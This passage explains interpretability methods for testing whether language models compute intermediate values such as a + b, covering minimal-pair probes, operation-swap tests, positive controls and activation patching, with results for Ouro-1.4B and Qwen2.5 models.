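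Merin first tested a value that the model doesn't need to compute, a digit in the question. He wrote 137 sets of ten maths problems, and the problems in each set differed only in the last digit of one number. He then subtracted each set's average activation from the activation for each problem, which removed what the ten had in common. A probe trained on these differences could identify the digit at the last token of the prompt, even in unfamiliar questions. Its average accuracy was 79% to 88% in three models, and it scored 92% to 97% in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, scored 12% to 27%, where guessing would score 10%. Even with about 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52%.

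The failure of an ordinary probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. A probe may also succeed even though the model never computed the value. When Merin added an irrelevant sentence about park benches and varied their colour, the minimal-pair probe identified the colour at least 99% of the time in one model. If every input leaves a trace at the last token, a probe that predicts a + b may be combining the traces of a and b itself.

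### Testing whether a value was computed

Merin's protocol for a candidate value such as a + b has four main steps:

1. Vary a and b together, and check whether a probe predicts a + b better than it could from separate copies of a and b.
2. Change the operation from a + b to a − b, and check whether the activations change to match.
3. Compare the result with artificial data that mix the inputs without computing the value.
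4. Replace the value inside the model, and see whether the answer changes.

The first step is to test for an interaction. In a simplified case, a and b are each 0 or 1, and the probe predicts whether their sum is odd. The correct outputs for (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. If the model only holds separate copies of a and b, a linear probe can compute only f(a) + g(b), whose interaction is always zero. A probe that performs better than this shows that the model has combined the inputs somehow, but an arbitrary mixture of them could also make a + b predictable.

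That is why the second step changes the operation. Merin applied it to Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs the same layers several times, using problems in which someone receives or loses stickers and then uses some. After removing copies of the inputs and the answer, he measured how much of the remaining variance each candidate value explained:

| | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Problem requires a + b | 0.6% | 0.4% |
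| Problem requires a − b | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The required value leads by 0.2 points in the first row and 0.7 in the second, an average of 0.45. A fixed preference for sums would raise one lead and lower the other equally, so averaging cancels it. Dividing the average lead by the average share for the required value, 0.7, gives a ratio of 0.64, or 0.63 with Merin's unrounded figures. The highest ratio in 420 artificial datasets was 0.19, and he had set the pass mark at 0.30.

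Ouro therefore passed, but the effect is tiny. The result also can't show that the model computed a + b first, because a + b equals the final answer plus c, and the model could have found the answer some other way. When Merin replaced the directions for a + b, the answer changed as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions. He considers it unresolved whether the model uses the value of a + b.

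Merin's original version of the second step compared probe accuracies, and it failed a positive control. He tested it on Qwen2.5-7B one token before the model wrote the value, when the value was certainly present. Probes could predict even random functions of a and b with 99% to 100% accuracy, so the test couldn't distinguish the required operation from the others. A revised test used shares of variance, which avoided this ceiling, and it passed two new controls. But in small transformers it gave positive results wherever the value was present, including places where the model didn't use it.

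Only the fourth step tests whether the model uses the information. Merin tested this with prompts asking for the capital of the country that contains a given city, so the model has to identify the country but never writes it. Replacing the country's directions with another country's at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. A simple readout at the last token of the prompt could identify the country 92% to 100% of the time in the later layers, but replacing the directions there had no effect.

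### A negative result with a gap in it

Merin then re-tested a claim by Kudo and colleagues that language models compute intermediate answers only while writing out their reasoning. The problems had the form "b = 3 + 2, a = 1 + b", where a is the answer. Before Qwen2.5-7B wrote any reasoning, a probe predicted b with 64% accuracy. This seems to contradict the claim, but the operation test was inconclusive at every position.

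The clearest evidence came from problems that the model answered directly. Merin took pairs of problems and replaced one problem's activations with the other's, in every layer, at all five tokens between b's equation and the token before the answer. If the model had been carrying b through those tokens, the answer should have changed to match the other problem's b. It did so in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the digit that differed changed the answer to match in 88% to 90% of pairs, so the method could detect an effect. This supports Kudo and colleagues' claim for direct answers, at least for b carried by itself. Merin's protocol couldn't settle the question for cases where the model wrote out its reasoning.

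### Controls for a prompt contrast

The result for direct answers also depended on the choice of pair. In the first contrast, both problems in each pair had the same answer. In an invented example, one problem has b = 5 and a = 1 + b, and the other has b = 4 and a = 2 + b. If the model carries b, inserting the 4 into the first problem should give 1 + 4 = 5. But if it already carries the finished answer, 6, the swap changes nothing, so the test can't detect it. Merin therefore added a second contrast using pairs with different answers, and in about 8% of them the model switched to the other problem's answer. He calls this result unclear because he had set a threshold of 10%, but without it the negative result would have looked more general than it was.

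Once researchers have found the circuits, testing transfer across conditions takes little extra work, because they only have to run each circuit on the other condition's prompts. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches per condition, so that differences between repeated searches aren't mistaken for differences between conditions. They also warn against a lenient scoring method that keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component. This method raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 points. Transfer doesn't show that a head's effect survives a change in an earlier head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally can't test this.

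A contrast also needs a comparison for the size of the input change, because any change may leave a detectable trace. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Merin replaced the digit with another digit or a random word, or added random noise to the numbers that represent it:

| Change | Distance between inputs | Ordinary probe | Minimal-pair probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another digit | 0.70 | 12–14% | 75–98% |
| Random word | 1.42 | 24–74% | 95–100% |
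| Random noise | 1.46 | 11–15% | 76–99% |

The minimal-pair probe could tell ten meaningless noise patterns apart about as well as ten digits, so its success with digits shows that the digits leave a consistent trace, not that the model processes them as numbers. Matching the size of the input change isn't enough for a fair comparison either, because the words and the noise were about equally far apart at the input, but the noise had a much smaller effect at the last token.

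A positive control should resemble the case it supports. Replacing the country worked well, but the country's signal was strong, and excluding the copied city name left 99% of it. In Merin's first test of direct answers, excluding the copied digits and the answer left only 35% to 54% of the directions for b, and replacing what remained changed the answer in 1% to 3% of pairs. In small models, the same kind of replacement had worked reliably only when at least 55% was left, so the few changed answers are weak evidence about whether Qwen used b.
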